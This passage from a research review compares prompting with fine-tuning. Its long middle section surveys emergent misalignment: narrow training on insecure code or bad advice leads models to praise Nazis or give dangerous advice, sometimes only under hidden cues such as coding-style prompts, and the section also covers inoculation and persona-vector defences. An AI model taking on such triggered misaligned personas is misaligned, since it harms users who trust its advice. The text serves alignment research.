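The added inferences helped more when each sentence was a separate training example. If an earlier sentence already makes the next one predictable, training on the next one changes little. For a correct token with probability p, the gradient on its score has size 1 − p, which is 0.99 when p is 1% but 0.01 when p is 99%. *New News* (2025) found an extreme case, in which putting the relevant context ahead of the training text almost completely stopped the weights from learning.

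Another option is to put the original text back in the prompt when a question needs it. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues argue in *Latent learning* (2025) that training mainly stores what the training task made explicit. A model that has learned to answer "Who did Plato teach?" may fail on "Who taught Aristotle?", even though it can answer both when the text is in the prompt. Models generalized better on many such problems when the researchers gave them relevant training examples at test time.

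A model can also do part of this itself by reasoning before it answers. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7,140 documents about invented categories. They then trained it to reason, first on a few examples of useful reasoning and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. On syllogisms, the model did about as well as one with all the documents in its prompt. Writing out two stored facts put both in its context, where it could combine them.

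This ability carried over to a second set of facts, which appeared only in the initial fine-tuning data. Training on added inferences about the first set did not improve results on the second. Reinforcement learning without written reasoning also did worse, so the gain did not come from the extra training alone. Chaudhry and colleagues mixed the model's original instruction and reasoning data into the fine-tuning, so damage to those skills is unlikely to explain the model's initial failures.

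Reasoning helped much less with strict reversals, which a model cannot solve by chaining other facts together. On the celebrity facts, ordinary fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts per question. The reasoning model had some success, but much less than a model with the facts in its prompt. When asked who swam with the mythical Kraken, for example, the reasoning model recalled one name after another, with each person's description, and looked for a match.

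This search uses every fact in its trained direction, from name to description. It works only if the model generates the right name and recalls its description correctly. To make it possible for the model to generate the right name, Chaudhry and colleagues had to include training examples in which it produced a random name from the dataset. A model with the sentence in its prompt does not have to guess, because it can attend directly from the description to the name beside it.

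## Character shifts caused by examples in context and in training

Fine-tuning can also change a model's character, or how it tends to behave across many topics. One example is emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from one topic to others. In some models, examples in a prompt have the same effect, so researchers can use it to compare the two methods. The methods seem to share some internal mechanisms, but how much they share depends on the model, the data and the type of fine-tuning.

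### Narrow examples in training

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In these examples, users asked for ordinary code, and the answers did not mention the security flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

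Most later studies use the same scoring. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. These models showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. It seems to matter whether the assistant in the examples is harming its user.

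### The same answers as demonstrations or as documents

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* reports a similar comparison without any training. Researchers put eight harmful answers about risky investments or extreme sports into the prompt of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then asked it 64 other questions. Some prompts presented the answers as demonstrations of how the assistant responds, and others presented them as documents to consult.

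Across ten different sets of answers, the misalignment rate was 30.0 percentage points higher with the demonstrations than with the documents for investments, and 31.6 points higher for sports. With the documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The difference was about as large on the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, medicine or crime.

The researchers then varied the presentation further, using one set of investment answers.

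| How the prompt presented the eight answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers from other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of the assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in that style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with an instruction to continue in that style | 68.0% |

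An instruction to continue in the style of safe documents produced no misalignment, so the harmful content was also necessary. A description of a misaligned character, without any examples, produced a misalignment rate of 68.8%.

The model read the same harmful advice in every row of the table, so reading the advice was not enough to make it misaligned. This fits the Bayesian idea that demonstrations shift the log-odds of a character, while a document is evidence about someone else. But the researchers acknowledge that ordinary instruction following predicts much the same pattern. A series of demonstrations may work as an unstated instruction to continue in a reckless style, which the model then obeys.

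With investment advice, the misalignment rate was about 40% with two to eight demonstrations but only 7.8% with 64. The rate should have risen if each demonstration added evidence for a reckless character. However, this test used only one set of examples, and Gemini refused more often when the prompt was long.

Many models did not respond to the demonstrations. In xAI's Grok 4.1, the difference between demonstrations and documents was 10.9 points for investments. It was zero in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters also showed no consistent difference, and the largest stayed at 0% even with 128 demonstrations.

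Yet fine-tuning on bad advice does misalign Qwen2.5 models. Nadaf found that a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, whereas the same model gave none after eight demonstrations in the other study. The two studies used different questions, and fine-tuning used far more examples. Still, a model that resists bad examples in its prompt can evidently be misaligned by training on similar ones.

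### Character and content in training data

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, argue that fine-tuning also spreads misalignment through character more than content. They trained two small open models on answers that a model wrote when its system prompt described an evil character. For comparison, they trained the same models on incorrect advice with no particular character. The incorrect advice caused almost no misalignment and lowered the models' scores on a knowledge test. The evil answers caused much more misalignment and left general knowledge almost unchanged.

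This comparison does not control for content, because an evil character's answers are probably more harmful as well as more obviously malicious. The low rate for incorrect advice is also unusual. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found a rate of about 22% after fully fine-tuning a larger Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice. Su and colleagues counted only answers with clear intent to harm, control or break rules, which may explain part of the difference.

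The two versions of the insecure-code data are a better test because they contain the same code. Nadaf repeated that experiment in Qwen2.5-14B and did not find the original pattern. Misalignment rates were 1.8–5.2% after training on the ordinary insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version.

The first gradient step did differ slightly in the expected direction. Nadaf measured how much this step favoured misaligned answers over aligned ones on unrelated questions. In 69% of 75 groups of questions, it favoured misaligned answers more when the insecure code lacked an educational purpose. The difference was only about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared. In this model, the framing of the training data mattered much less than the framing of a prompt did in Gemini.

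### Directions taken from contrasting prompts

Chen, Arditi and colleagues provided a way to compare the internal routes in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They ran a model under system prompts that called for a trait, such as evil, and under prompts that discouraged it. The persona vector is the difference between the average hidden states:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait)

Persona vectors come from a prompted model and require no fine-tuning, unlike the steering vectors that Wang, Engels and colleagues extracted from LoRA. If fine-tuning changes the average hidden state by Δ, the shift along a trait with persona vector v is Δ·v/‖v‖. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how persona vectors predicted the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. Adding a vector brought out its trait, and subtracting it suppressed the trait.

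Nadaf extended the idea by removing such directions during training. To find them, Nadaf ran each response through an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B model twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after one describing a careful speaker. Because the response was identical both times, any difference in the model's hidden states came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf summarized the differences as four directions for each of four topics, and found that the directions for different topics overlapped far more than chance would predict.

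Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the shared directions from its hidden states. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model raised misalignment from 0% to as much as 45.4%, while a random vector of equal length had no effect.

This is good evidence that something a prompt can activate also takes part in fine-tuning, but the intervention was not very precise. It stopped the model from learning even the narrow bad advice in its training data, so it may have removed the ability to represent any bad character. The random directions probably also carried much less of the model's normal activity. When Nadaf removed the directions from an already misaligned model, misalignment fell by only 36%. The model may have had other ways to express the behaviour by then,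 or removing the directions may work less well after training.

Preventing the weight updates from writing directly along these directions barely changed misalignment (26.6% compared with 26.7%). Training can evidently affect the same hidden-state directions through different weight changes, so comparing weights alone could miss the shared mechanism.

Other direct comparisons give conflicting results. *Personality Vector* (2025) reports a cosine similarity above 0.90 at every layer between models with a prompted personality and models with a trained one. But it compares whole hidden states, and a large shared component can inflate their similarity. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares directions instead. In a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on risky financial advice, the main direction linked to misalignment had a cosine similarity of about 0.17 to persona vectors. That is well above chance for vectors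 with this many dimensions, but it leaves about 97% of the direction's squared length unexplained.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer mismatch between prompting and fine-tuning. The researchers trained a probe to predict a model's preferences from its hidden states. When they moved the probe from one prompted character to another, its predictions usually correlated with the model's actual preferences at 0.4 to 0.7. They then fine-tuned a large Qwen model to behave like a sadist. Moving the probe between this model and the default assistant gave correlations of −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. The experiment covered only one trained character, but it suggests that training can reorganize preferences in a way that prompts do not.

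Even so, the original model's hidden states contain some information about what fine-tuning will do. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, the trained models' answers were more aligned on some questions than on others, and hidden states recorded before training explained 20% to 50% of that variation.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning can move in opposite directions

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The instruction-tuned model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA at rank 32 and 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning. Training on secure code instead gave a rate 3.3 points lower with LoRA and about the same with full fine-tuning.

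Researchers calculated a misalignment direction by subtracting the average hidden state on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. The change that rank-1 LoRA fine-tuning made to the hidden states had a cosine similarity of 0.17 to this direction. The similarity fell to 0.11 at rank 32 and 0.05 at rank 64, and misalignment also fell as the rank increased. Full fine-tuning moved the hidden states away from the direction, with a similarity of −0.10.

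The movement away was probably not a response to the insecure code, because full fine-tuning on secure code had nearly the same effect (four-run averages of −0.065 for secure code and −0.073 for insecure code). Drake and Eberstadt took the direction from misaligned LoRA models, which makes some similarity to LoRA more likely. But LoRA on secure code hardly moved along that direction, so the positive result seems specific to the insecure examples.

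They propose that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it activates a misaligned character that already makes such code more likely. Full fine-tuning can learn the skill separately. In the untrained model, moving along the misalignment direction reduced the loss more on insecure code than on secure code. After full fine-tuning, doing so made almost no difference.

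This explanation does not mean that full fine-tuning is safe in general. Full fine-tuning also misaligns GPT-4o when the data are insecure code, and it misaligned Qwen2.5-32B when the data were the bad medical advice. Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction reduced its misalignment rate from about 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction left the rate near 22%. Misalignment from full fine-tuning can therefore also depend on such a direction.

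The direction is not the same for every dataset. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model did not reduce its misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the same kind of transfer between two versions of an Olmo model increased misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt found that the directions for financial and sports advice had a similarity of 0.57, which fell to 0.04 after they corrected for the general shape of the hidden-state space. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a partial overlap in the attention heads involved.

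Some of this inconsistency may come from the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that seemingly minor properties of the data, including response length, strongly affected the results. In any case, a prompt that activates one misaligned character need not match every model misaligned by fine-tuning.

### Training with a prompt that already calls for the trait

A prompt can also change what fine-tuning teaches. In inoculation prompting, a developer adds to the training examples a system prompt that calls for an unwanted trait, then removes the prompt when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training prompt called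 for capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish without them.

The probable reason is that the prompt makes the trait more predictable, which leaves less for training to change. Context placed before a training text weakens learning from that text in the same way. If a share q of the training answers has the trait and the model produces it with probability p, a gradient step on the choice of whether to show the trait raises its log-odds in proportion to q − p. When every training answer has the trait, a prompt that raises p from 0.02 to 0.90 reduces q − p from 0.98 to 0.10. If only 60% of the training answers had the trait, the same prompt would make q − p equal to −0.30, and training would reduce the trait. Wichers and colleagues, in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found a case of this reversal. They also found that prompts that bring out a trait more strongly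 generally inoculate against it better.

Inoculation also works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three training sets, including insecure code, and misalignment nearly disappeared. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but an almost identical prompt that didn't mention errors did not.

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did. A similar experiment with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well. The success with Bob suggests that inoculation depends on the behaviour a prompt brings out rather than its literal wording.

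The simple account has some difficulty explaining misalignment, because safety-trained models often refuse to act evil. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that several inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the misaligned behaviour before training.

Inoculation shows that prompts and training can substitute for each other in reducing the loss, but they need not share an internal mechanism to do so, because any prompt that makes the training answers more predictable will shrink the gradient. Drake and Eberstadt presented insecure code as a legitimate security exercise, which reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 0.0% and almost eliminated LoRA's movement along the misalignment direction. Their prompt probably made insecure code likely without activating a misaligned character.

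Steering during training can have similar effects. Chen and colleagues prevented models from acquiring a trait by adding the trait's persona vector during training. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from its misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, misalignment roughly doubled, from 24% to 50%. Steering in random directions did not increase it. They suggest that training compensated for the steering by moving the model further toward the misalignment direction, and that this extra movement remained once the steering stopped. Nadaf's method removed the directions instead of steering away from them, which may be why it had the opposite effect.

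### Traits that return with cues from training

An inoculated model may still have learned the trait, but only for prompts that resemble those used in training. Tan and colleagues found that even the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back misalignment in models inoculated while training on insecure code.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result with other harmless prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code, so the inoculated training must have created the response to them.

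They also trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt asking for obviously wrong answers. GPT-4.1 should already have been likely to give answers it had written itself under that prompt, so training on them should have changed little. After that training, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were still misaligned when the prompt was restored, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Part of the remaining effect may come from the researchers' filter, which removed every training answer containing a word that began with "a" so that the model would have something to learn.

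Conditional misalignment also occurs without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. At most 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, as in a coding task. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational version of the insecure code also gave misaligned answers, 7.1% on average, when the question came with a similar educational explanation.

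The cues seem to work by putting the model into a state like the one it was in during training. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice, using the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt as the inoculation. The 7-billion-parameter models then gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt.

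For many other system prompts, Kwon and colleagues measured how similar the hidden state just before the answer was to the average state on the training examples. The rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misalignment was 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.77 in larger ones. Similarity between the prompts' texts predicted misalignment less well, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. In a separate test with capital letters, the correlations were at least 0.90 for hidden states and slightly negative for text.

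These results are correlational. They come from hidden states recorded after fine-tuning, so the training itself may have made the model represent the effective prompts similarly. If the same similarities in the original model predicted the cues equally well, that would be better evidence that fine-tuning had attached the trait to a state that prompts could already produce.

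## Does fine-tuning only install what a prompt could trigger?

If fine-tuning only attaches behaviour to internal states that prompts can already produce, it adds less than it seems to. The general version of this idea is that fine-tuning mainly makes permanent what a suitable prompt could have triggered. It depends on three premises:

1. The pretrained model already contains the behaviour.
2. Some usable prompt brings it out.
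3. Fine-tuning brings it out by the same internal means as the prompt.

The first two can be true while the last is false. For example, four demonstrations were enough to make Gröger and colleagues' models answer in French, but the average change the demonstrations caused was nearly perpendicular to the vectors that LoRA added.

### What counts as reachable

The claim that a prompt can bring out a behaviour has three versions. In the weakest, some input placed before the query produces the behaviour, however long or strange that input is. This includes soft prompts, which are trained vectors that need not correspond to any words. The second version matches the ordinary sense of prompting and requires a reasonably short text to produce the behaviour. The strongest also requires the prompted model to be as reliable as the fine-tuned one across different wordings, longer conversations and different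 ways of choosing tokens.

Being able to trigger a behaviour with some prompt is a weak condition, which a model can meet without any pretraining. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that a single attention layer with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions if it has the right soft prompt. In their construction, the layer approximates a weighted average of known values of the function, giving the most weight to values at points near the query. The prompt contains the information about the function, and the random network only does the averaging. Success with a soft prompt therefore does not show that the pretrained model already contained the behaviour.

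### Turning base models into assistants

The best-known evidence for the idea comes from chat assistants. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model gets its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that training it as an assistant mainly teaches it a format for using them.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested this by comparing Llama 2 7B with its chat version. They had the chat model answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The exceptions were mostly tokens that reflected style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot".

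These percentages make the models look more alike than they are, because the base model was always continuing text that the chat model had begun. In a 100-token answer, about eight tokens would be outside the base model's top three, and a single one can determine the rest of the answer, as when it starts with "I cannot" instead of "Here are".

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without training, by putting instructions and three example exchanges in the base model's prompt. The example answers acknowledged the question, gave detailed points and ended with a summary. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or outperformed their fine-tuned versions on a test set the team had put together.

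*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tried the same prompt on more models using MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10.

| Model | First turn: prompted base / fine-tuned | Second turn: prompted base / fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 |
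| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 |

On the first turn, the prompt scored slightly higher than fine-tuning in Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1 but 1.0 to 1.3 points lower in the other three models. The prompt did worse on the second turn, partly because its example exchanges had only one turn. Two-turn examples raised the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the fine-tuned model's 7.73.

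The developers had trained the fine-tuned models on far more than three examples, so the table does not compare prompting and training on equal data. Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples, using between 3 and 4,000 of them. With high-quality examples, the two methods scored almost the same on the first turn. Fine-tuning was clearly better on the second turn, where the prompted model did worse than the base model with no examples.

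The examples seem to work largely by conveying a style. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.25 on MT-Bench without examples, 6.95 with three example exchanges, and 6.83 with only the answers from those exchanges. When each answer followed the wrong question, the score fell to 5.69. But the questions mattered more with six examples, where complete exchanges scored 7.81 and answers alone scored 6.98. The 7.81 is somewhat inflated because the researchers had chosen three of the six examples for their effect on the MT-Bench score.

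Fine-tuning also made the models less sensitive to how tokens were sampled. When sampling always picked the most likely token, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 with no prompt and 7.00 with the three examples. Without a prompt, it did much worse under some other sampling settings, while the fine-tuned version did well under all of them. The three examples gave the base model much of the same stability, but not at the most random setting. A base model can act as an assistant with little or no help, but the short prompts tested so far do not make it as reliable as a fine-tuned one.

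### Training on problems the model can already solve

Chat style is fairly superficial, so mathematics is a harder test. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn from long worked solutions. They had Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base attempt each problem in a large set eight times, and for each model kept the problems it solved at least seven times. This left 444 problems for the 8B model and 643 for the 14B model. They then trained each model only on worked solutions to its own easy problems.

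On five mathematics tests, the models improved about as much as they did with a similar amount of training on 3,000 randomly chosen problems. Since the models could already solve the training problems, they cannot have improved mainly by learning the answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that the training mostly taught them to organize existing knowledge into careful, step-by-step reasoning.

Training on solutions with wrong final answers helped about as much as training on correct ones. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 19.1% to 43.2% with incorrect solutions and to 42.8% with correct ones. Training on incorrect solutions even raised its accuracy on the training problems themselves, from 13.1% to 34.6%. Many of these solutions were probably sound apart from a slip, so the results do not show that models can learn from bad reasoning.

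Repeated attempts show how much the base model could already do. Qwen3-4B-Base solved an average of 62.8% of the test problems at least once in 16 attempts, although only 19.1% of its individual attempts succeeded. After training on correct solutions with the standard loss, it solved 69.6% at least once. With a different loss, it solved 62.5% at least once, slightly below the base model, but its accuracy on individual attempts rose to 44.1%. Most of the improvement was therefore in reliability. Some of it may come from steadier choice of tokens, since the test sampled tokens fairly randomly, and Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuned models tolerate this better than base models.

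This is good evidence that the pretrained models already contained much of what they needed, and it fits the earlier finding that training nothing but added vectors recovers most of the gain in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about prompts, because the experiment did not test whether a prompt could produce the same improvement. The habit of reasoning at length could also be partly new, even if the models already had the mathematical knowledge.

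### Facts without a way to use them

A pretrained model can contain the facts a behaviour requires but lack a way to retrieve them. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* demonstrates this with a two-layer transformer and artificial text about 256 subjects, each with eight kinds of fact. Each pretraining text covered one subject. A long run of filler tokens preceded each fact, and the pattern of the tokens indicated which kind of fact would follow.

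The model learned the facts and could supply the right one after the right filler. But its accuracy was close to zero on prompts like "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where only the examples indicate that the answer should be a country. After the researchers fine-tuned it on such prompts for half of the subjects, it could answer them for the other half too.

Fine-tuning cannot have taught the model facts about subjects missing from the fine-tuning data. It taught the model to infer from examples which kind of fact to give, and a compact representation of the kind of fact, much like a task vector, appeared in the hidden states. Before fine-tuning, a prompt with suitable filler could have made the model state any single fact, but demonstrations could not, so the ability to learn from demonstrations was new.

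The model also did well after fine-tuning on examples with one to five filler tokens between subject and fact, although the test prompts had none, so it had not just memorized the test format. Real language models train on text full of lists and tables, so they often have this ability from the start, as the capitals prompt shows. The experiment proves that fine-tuning can add a way of using knowledge, but it doesn't show how often this happens in large models.

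### Which coins a prompt can imitate

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, worked out which tasks a prompt can bring out of an ideal Bayesian predictor. Suppose a model trains on sequences of coin flips. Each sequence comes from a different coin, and every probability of heads between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the ideal prediction is

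P(heads) = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

A developer now wants the model to predict heads with 20% probability. Given a prompt of 100 coin flips with 20 heads, the model predicts heads with probability 21/102, or 20.6%. A longer prompt can bring the prediction as close to 20% as the developer wants and keep it there.

Suppose instead that each new sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. The ideal predictor starts by giving heads a 50% chance. After three heads in a row, the second coin is 64 times as likely as the first, so the prediction rises to 79%, and it never exceeds 80% however many heads follow.

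No sequence of flips makes the pretrained model behave this way. Without a prompt, it predicts heads with 80% probability after three heads, which is about right, but with 92% after ten, which is too high. With a prompt of 50 heads and 50 tails, it starts at 50% but reaches only 51% after three heads. The model's distribution over the coin's probability of heads always has a single peak, but the new task needs two, one for each coin. Pretraining included both coins, but no prompt can restrict the model to those two.

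Genewein and colleagues confirmed this in small transformers and LSTMs. A soft prompt of six vectors made both kinds of network predict the single coin optimally, which no prompt of six real flips could do. For the pair of coins, neither real flips nor even a soft prompt of 25 vectors was enough. Full fine-tuning reached the optimum in both kinds of network, and LoRA did so in the transformer.

The limit depends on what the model learned in pretraining. If it had trained only on those two coins, a balanced prompt would leave both possibilities open. Genewein and colleagues also show that a prompt could make an ideal predictor covering all computable processes imitate any of them, though the prompt might have to be very long. A user can tell a language model in words that there are two coins, which isn't possible with a model trained only on coin flips. But a task that no combination of the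 language model's learned behaviours covers would still require new weights. Consistent with this, Xie and colleagues' transformers failed on concepts absent from their training data.

### What a prefix cannot do to attention

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) argue in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that a prefix cannot change the relative amounts of attention a head gives to later tokens within a layer. If a head attends three times as much to one word as to another, it will keep doing so after a prefix is added. Fine-tuning could reverse that ratio because it can change the query and key matrices.

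They demonstrated the problem with a small transformer that had learned to sort digits in ascending order. When it began its answer, its attention head attended mainly to the smallest digits. After full fine-tuning, it attended to the largest digits first and sorted in descending order. A trained prefix could not make it sort in descending order, and the output was no longer sorted at all. This method, prefix-tuning, trains separate vectors for every layer and can do anything an ordinary prompt can, so an ordinary prompt would have failed too.

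Petrov and colleagues confirmed the limit in the first layer of LLaMA, but *PrefixMemory-Tuning* found that a prefix can indirectly change the attention pattern in deeper layers. The 2023 version of the claim says that prompts and prefixes cannot teach a model tasks that need new attention patterns, but Genewein and colleagues quote a later version as saying that prompts and prefixes may not be able to. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes a proof that a suitable pretrained transformer with a trained prefix can approximate any continuous function using a single attention head, if the transformer's depth grows with the length of the input.

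### Datasets that no prompt can teach

Results of this kind can conflict because some are about a transformer designed for the proof, while others are about a transformer whose weights are already fixed. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves a result of each type. It constructs a transformer that soft prompts can turn into a close approximation of any sufficiently smooth function. The transformer's weights contain a long list of functions, and the prompt selects one. But for a given single-layer transformer, the paper proves that there are simple datasets that no prompt of any length can make it memorize.

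An example with one attention head shows how fine-tuning can do something that no prefix can. Suppose two inputs end in the same token, the head outputs 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and a new task requires these outputs to be swapped. Because the last token is the same, both inputs have the same query, and any prefix moves both outputs part of the way towards the same value c. Moving the first output from 0 to 1 requires c to be at least 1, but moving the second from 1 to 0 requires c to be 0 or less, so no prefix can do both. Changing the weights that process the head's output could swap the results.

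Wang and colleagues also give conditions under which even a transformer with many layers can learn only invertible functions from a prompt, which never give two inputs the same output. Such a transformer could not learn from a prompt to sort reviews into positive and negative. But their theorems require the output vectors to match exactly, while a language model only has to give the right token the highest score. The results prove that changing weights can do things that prompting cannot, but they may have little bearing on everyday tasks.

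The finite number of prompts made of real words further limits what they can do. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰ ten-token prompts. A table of one-token answers to 100 questions has 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible versions, so ten-token prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of them. This matters for arbitrary facts, such as a list of new passwords, but less for useful tasks, which usually follow a pattern the model may already know.

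*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves more general results for prompts made of real words. If a transformer fails at a long task without a prompt, a prompt much shorter than the task will rarely fix this. If the prompt is much longer than the task, the model will usually give the same answer to all queries that have the same length and last token. Prompts roughly proportional in length to the task avoid both problems and can help some transformers with some tasks.

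They also prove that deciding whether a working prompt of reasonable length exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. No known method solves every problem of this kind efficiently, so a failed search for a prompt is weak evidence that none exists. This makes it hard to refute the idea that fine-tuning installs only what a prompt could trigger.

### Measuring what fine-tuning adds

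Chlon and Huang propose a way to compare what a model gains from data in its prompt with what it gains from training on the same data. They measure a prediction by its code length, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct outcome. The code length is 1 bit if p is 50% and 3 bits if p is 12.5%. The gain is the number of bits that the prompt or the training saves on new queries, and on average

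gain = information stored + correction of the prior − decoding loss

The information stored is what the prompt or the new weights hold about the answer. The correction of the prior is what the model gains by learning how often each answer occurs in general, including which answers are allowed. The decoding loss is how far the model's predictions fall short of the best possible use of the information stored.

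Suppose the answer to every question is "yes" or "no", equally often, but the untouched model gives each word a probability of 12.5% and spreads the rest over other words. Its code length is then 3 bits per answer. Knowing that only these two answers are possible reduces this to 1 bit, so the correction of the prior is worth 2 bits. If the prompt also contains enough information to determine each answer, the information stored is the remaining 1 bit. A model that learns only the format from this prompt gives each word 50% and gains 2 bits, so its decoding loss is 1 bit.

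If fine-tuning on the same data makes the model assign 90% probability to the right answer, the code length falls to 0.15 bits, which is 0.85 bits less than with the prompt. Since the prompt already contained everything needed, this advantage can come only from the prompted model's decoding loss. Whenever all the data fit in the context window, fine-tuning cannot beat prompting by more than that loss.

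Chlon and Huang applied this to GPT-2 with passages from Shakespeare. Fine-tuning on four passages that fitted into the context window beat reading them in the prompt by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, which means giving the correct token about 27% to 46% more probability on average. The fine-tuned model had no extra information about Shakespeare, so the prompted model must have lost at least that much by using its prompt poorly.

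GPT-2 dates from 2019, and fine-tuning should add less to models that learn better from their prompts. Chlon and Huang trained a small transformer to learn regression in context, and its decoding loss was only 0.27 to 0.43 bits over a query of 16 examples. When the data fitted in the window, every fine-tuning schedule they tried made this model worse. But when the window held only the last eight examples, fine-tuning did better once there were at least 128 to learn from.

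The GPT-2 result shows that fine-tuning can achieve something that putting the same text in the prompt does not, but a different prompt might have done as well. The accounting also measures predictions, not mechanisms.

### The same behaviour by different means

Even if a prompt and fine-tuning produce a behaviour equally reliably, they may do so in different ways. In Snell and colleagues' addition experiment, the first two premises held but the third failed, because the fine-tuned student didn't use the written working that the prompted model relied on. In other cases, prompting and fine-tuning seem to use the same mechanism, as with the circuit that led Gupta and colleagues' models to follow wrong hints.

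How fine-tuning changes a model internally also depends on the kind of fine-tuning. LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same insecure code moved the hidden states of Drake and Eberstadt's model in opposite directions, so a prompt's effect on those states could match only one of the two. Fine-tuning can also fail to install an ability that the same text would trigger in a prompt. For example, a model fine-tuned on "A is B" can fail to infer "B is A", even though it can make that inference when "A is B" is in the prompt.

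Fine-tuning can also change how a model uses its prompts in general. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B attended more to documents in its prompt after fine-tuning with eight relevant documents alongside each training example, in all four subject areas tested. A lasting change in how much a model attends to whatever documents it receives is different from a behaviour that one particular prompt would have triggered. More attention does not guarantee better use of the documents, however, as He and Hu showed.
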